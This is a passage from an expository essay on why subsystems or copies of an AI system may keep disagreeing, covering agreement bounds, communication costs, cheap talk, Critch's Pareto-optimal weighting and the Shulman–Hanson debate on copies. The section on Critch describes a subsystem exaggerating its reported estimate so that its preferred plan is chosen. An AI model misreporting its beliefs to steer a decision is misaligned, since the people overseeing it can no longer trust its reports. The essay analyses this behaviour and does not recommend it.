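Now add the M equations together. Suppose that with probability above δ there is at least one plan on which A and B differ by more than ε. In those states the squared differences add up to more than ε², so the mean of their sum is more than δε². Each message that leaves such a disagreement therefore raises the sum of the M mean squares by more than δε². This sum can't exceed M, so at most

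M/(δε²)

messages can leave a disagreement about any of the plans. For ten plans and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 10,000 messages, each containing ten numbers. Since each mean square can rise by at most 1/4, as in the case of one quantity, 2,500 are enough. Collina and colleagues' limit for calibrated parties grows with the number of quantities in the same way.

Separate conversations about each plan would not be shorter than one joint conversation. For the chance of any disagreement to stay below δ, each of the M conversations would need a failure probability of δ/M. Together they would take up to M²/(δε²) messages of one number each, which is as many numbers as the joint conversation takes. A conversation about one plan can also reveal facts that reopen the disagreement about another. This can't happen at the end of a joint conversation because the guarantee covers all the plans at once.

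The 2ε argument uses only the estimates for the subsystems' two favourite plans. If the subsystems agree closely about those plans, they can ignore a large disagreement about a third plan that both rate far lower.

### New data during the conversation

Aaronson's reasoners have all their data before they start to talk, whereas real subsystems keep collecting it. If the question is about something fixed, such as plan X's long-run success rate, his limit on the number of messages after which they still disagree holds however fast new data arrives. Aaronson doesn't state this, but his mean-square proof still works. Over the states in which A would announce a given number, B's next estimate still averages that number, whatever B has learned in the meantime, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The shared prior must cover the future data too, so that both subsystems know what each might still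 observe.

A stream of data can keep a disagreement alive if the quantity itself keeps changing. Suppose the profit from plan X depends on supplier prices, which only A sees, and on customer orders, which only B sees. In a typical hour, each of them moves the profit by £1,000, up or down at random and independently. At noon A and B tell each other everything. After h hours without another exchange, A's estimate includes all the price changes and none of the changes in orders since noon, and B's includes the reverse. Their estimates then typically differ by

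√(2h) thousand pounds.

After two hours the typical gap is £2,000, and after eight hours it is £4,000. A and B must talk every half hour to keep it within £1,000. If each message takes half an hour to arrive, the typical gap is £1,000 even when they send messages constantly. A knows that B hasn't seen the latest prices, so A expects a gap and can't infer from it that B has made a mistake. The same is true of B's view of A.

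The subsystems can have different estimates and still prefer the same plan. If X's estimated profit was £10,000 higher than Y's at noon and Y's profit is fixed, each subsystem's estimate for X has typically moved by only £2,800 after eight hours, so both almost certainly still prefer X. If the two estimates were equal at noon, A and B would prefer different plans about half the time, because each would base its preference on its own half of the news.

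### Deadlines and the cost of talking

Some disagreements last because the subsystems have to act before they can finish talking. If the deadline allows T messages, the mean-square argument shows that the mean squared gaps between each announcement and the listener's next estimate add up to at most 1/4, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/(4T). The root-mean-square gap after that message is at most 1/(2√T), which is 0.16 for ten messages and 0.05 for a hundred. Halving this bound takes four times as many messages.

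Even without a deadline, talking may cost more than it is worth. In the choice between plans X and Y, suppose A knows that B has run 60 separate trials but hasn't heard the results. A can calculate from its own eight successes in ten trials that B's results have about an 11% chance of changing its choice. On average, hearing them would raise the probability of success by about 0.7 percentage points. If a success is worth £10,000, the results are worth about £66 to A. If the delay in getting them would cost £100, A does better to choose X without asking.

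B has even less reason to listen, because it knows that nothing in A's data can change its choice. Even if all ten of A's trials had succeeded, B's estimate for X would rise only to 0.57, still below Y's 0.60. B does have a reason to share its own data, because it can expect its 60 trials to improve A's choice, and it wants A's plan to succeed too.

A and B can thus keep disagreeing even though they share a goal and a prior and reason perfectly. This happens because sending the evidence that would end the disagreement would take more resources than the evidence is worth.

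### Long lists of plans and unequal budgets

Limits on computation also cause disagreements, and these grow when there are many plans to compare. Suppose 20 plans all succeed half the time, and A estimates each one from 100 simulated runs while B uses 10,000. A's estimates will have a standard error of about 0.05. A's favourite will be the plan whose simulated runs happened to go best, so A will rate it at about 0.59 on average, while B will rate it at about 0.50. A will therefore estimate that giving up its favourite lowers the chance of success by about 0.09, even though all the plans are equally likely to succeed.

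This error increases with the length of the list. With 1,000 equally good plans, A's favourite would appear to have a 66% chance of success. Sharing a goal and a model of the world doesn't prevent this, and A can't detect it by checking any single estimate, since each is unbiased. A can correct it by running 100 new simulations of the favourite alone, which will average 0.50, or by adopting B's figures if it knows that B ran more simulations.

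### Slightly different goals

The parts of a real system may have goals that are only nearly the same, which gives them a reason to slant their reports. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in 1982 in a model of cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that the listener can't verify.

In an example of their model, B decides what share of a budget to spend on testing an update. The right share depends on facts that only A knows, and B considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely to be right. B wants to spend the right share, while A wants B to spend 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share spent and the share it wants. If B believed A's reports of the right share, A would overstate it by 0.1. B would learn to subtract 0.1, A would then add more, and exact reports would soon be uninformative.

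A can still report honestly if its message is rough. Suppose A reports only whether the right share is above or below 0.3, and B then spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.65 for "above" and 0.15 for "below". If the right share is exactly 0.3, A wants B to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so A has no preference between the messages. A prefers the low message when the right share is below 0.3 and the high message when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

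If the two goals differ by b, A can usefully send at most n distinct messages, where n is the largest whole number for which 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1.

| Difference between the goals | Most distinct messages |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 22 |

Small differences in goals can therefore leave large disagreements about facts. When A's and B's goals differ by 0.1, B's typical error after hearing A's message is 0.18. B would do better to let A decide. A would always overspend by 0.1, so the typical error would be only 0.1.

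Cheap talk assumes that A can't commit in advance to an honest way of reporting. Collina and colleagues assumed that an AI system can, because releasing a fixed model fixes how it will reply. They showed that competition between such systems can make up for their differing goals. This result needs no assumptions about the distribution of evidence if the user tests all the systems during an evaluation period and then consults only the one that serves her best. It still requires some weighted combination of the systems' goals to be close to hers, and their experiments suggest that this is realistic. They reworded a prompt 100 times to produce 100 slightly different judges of ethical scenarios, and the best weighted combination came substantially closer to the original prompt's verdicts than any single judge did. This suggests that a developer could tolerate some random error in each subsystem's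 goal, but not an error that all of them share.

### Acting together without agreeing

A system whose parts still disagree can act as a unit if it has a rule for choosing, and the simplest rule is to appoint one decider. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi and colleagues compare their decider, Charlie, to a command centre for a swarm of drones. They note that the decider can also be one of the informed parties, such as a doctor who consults a diagnostic model, with only a slight change in the amount of communication.

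A needs very little information from B to choose between plans X and Y. With 70 trials in all, X is better if there were at least 43 successes. If B saw 43 or more, X is better whatever A saw, and if B saw 32 or fewer, Y is. So B sends "X", "Y" or the number of successes A must have seen for X to be better, and A chooses accordingly. The 12 possible messages fit in four bits. Before any trials, each of B's 61 possible counts is equally likely, and A's data affects the choice for only ten of them.

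Here B saw 30 successes, so it sends "Y". B sends "Y" only when it has seen 32 or fewer, so A's estimate for X falls to about 0.52, while B's stays at 0.50. The subsystems now agree on which plan is better, although they never exchanged estimates and their estimates still differ.

A subsystem that isn't persuaded may still do best by going along with the decider. Suppose a plan succeeds only if both A and B work on it. If B has irrevocably started on Y, working on Y gives A a 60% chance of success and working on X gives it none, so A works on Y although it still believes X would have been better.

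### Weighting by track record

When nobody knows which subsystem reasons better, a decision-maker can learn this from their forecasts. It starts with equal weights and, after each outcome, multiplies each subsystem's weight by the probability that the subsystem gave to that outcome. Suppose A forecasts a 75% chance of success on each trial, B forecasts 50%, and five of the first ten trials succeed. B's forecasts gave this sequence about 4.2 times the probability that A's did, so B's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 81%.

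Under this rule, the probability that the weighted forecast gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the probabilities given by the two subsystems, so it is always at least half that of the better subsystem. The weighted forecast's total log loss is therefore at most one bit more than the better subsystem's, however many forecasts they make. But this only guarantees that the weighted forecast will do nearly as well as the better subsystem, and no set of weights would help in the case of the two random bits.

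### Critch's result on jointly optimal policies

Weighting by prediction also follows from a more general requirement, Pareto optimality. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two parties with different beliefs and goals who build one machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

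His example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance it will look green, and Bob thinks the reverse. Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an equal split.

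A machine that kept the relative weight of the two parties' goals fixed could not do this. If Alice's share of the weight were below 1/3, Bob would always get the whole cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 they would always split it, and above 2/3 Alice would always get it all. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two of these outcomes tie, but Critch shows that even then one of the parties expects less than 27.

Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. The policy evaluates each party's goal using that party's own beliefs and maximises the weighted sum. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and giving the cake to Alice scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. If the parties have the same beliefs, they assign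 the observations the same probability, so their relative weights never change. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a conference version of the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tested it with a simple agent in a simple environment.

Critch's parties have different goals, but the formula also covers subsystems that share a goal. Each party's weighted term then contains that goal, so the machine maximises it under a weighted average of the two sets of beliefs. The shift in weight is ordinary Bayesian learning about which set is right.

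Suppose that A and B have exchanged all their evidence and still disagree because their priors differ. The machine they belong to must choose between plans X and Y twice. A is certain that X succeeds 75% of the time, B is certain that it succeeds 50% of the time, and Y succeeds 60% of the time. The machine starts by giving A and B equal weight, so its probability that X will succeed is 0.625 and it tries X first. If X succeeds, A's weight rises to 0.6, the probability rises to 0.65, and the machine uses X again. If X fails, A's weight falls to 1/3, the probability falls to 0.583, and the machine switches to Y. The machine has a definite policy and responds sensibly to the results, even though neither subsystem changes its mind.

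Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's posteriors and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, perfect Bayesians with a common prior could not do this, so his result is useful for subsystems that have different priors or fail to update correctly. He leaves open what to do when one party knows that the other has seen something it has not, but suggests that the first party might give up some control over the machine in return for the other's information. Subsystems with the same goal and the same prior don't need such a trade, since each gains when the other knows more.

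He also warns that parties may misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. This can happen even when their goals are identical. Suppose Y succeeds 65% of the time and a decider averages the two subsystems' estimates for X. If A honestly reports 0.75 and B reports 0.50, the average is 0.625 and the decider picks Y. A is sure that X is better, so it can report 0.90 instead, which raises the average to 0.70 and gets X chosen. A exaggerates to help reach the shared goal, and only because it is confident in its own prior. Weighting by track record discourages this over many decisions, because A expects an exaggerated forecast to lower its weight, but may not prevent it in a single important decision.

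### Whether copies of one AI would stay united

The longest-running argument about unity among copies started with emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, because he expected them to be more productive. An employer could save a copy in its most alert state, start a fresh one for every short task and delete it afterwards. Copies that cared about their own survival would resist this. In a 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

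Shulman recognised that copies might develop different values as they had different experiences. He proposed replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. These copies could staff a whole army, police force or civil service with identical motives, and they could solve collective action problems without laws to enforce their agreements.

Replacing copies also removes disagreements about means, but partly by deleting the evidence behind them. If B is reset before it reports its 60 trials, the next copy of B will agree with any other fresh copy about plan X, but neither will know the results of those trials. The old copy could leave a note containing its two numbers. Bedaywi and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a limited context must likewise choose which findings to keep for its later self. A note is enough for a count of successes,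 but not for a skill acquired over months of practice. Shulman allows for this by having new snapshots saved after a copy has learned something useful. Each specialised snapshot can then be copied many times, but parts of the system will again know different things.

Hanson pressed this point in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their adaptations, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A central version that allows only short-lived copies of itself avoids this divergence but innovates less. Hanson also doubted that a large mind keeps its values in a small file, separate from everything else it has learned. If it doesn't, its values will drift along with its skills, and finding and correcting the drift could take a lot of resources.

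Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He points out that species and human organisations often enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it at larger scales. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would give copies most of the benefits Shulman describes, at lower cost.

The evidence from species and firms is weaker than it looks, because no animal or company has been able to restore its members from a saved state. Unlike employees, Shulman's copies start with identical dispositions that others can inspect and test in advance. But his argument mainly concerns loyalty, and a loyal copy can still be wrong about which plan works. Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same work will find it easier to coordinate, and rejects only the inference that they would form a united group on the scale of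 a civilisation. Both could be right if identical copies in one department coordinate easily while specialists spread across a continent do not.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman studied lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future for a very long time. They argued in 2022 that institutions run by advanced AI could store a detailed description of their goals digitally, correct any copying errors, and pursue those goals faithfully for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Error correction wouldn't speed up communication between an institution's branches, though. If two branches were four light years apart, each would learn what the other had seen at least four years late. For a quantity that drifts at random, as the profit from plan X did, the typical gap grows with the square root of the delay. With a four-year delay it would be about 265 times as large as with a half-hour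 delay, even if the branches had identical goals and reported everything they observed.
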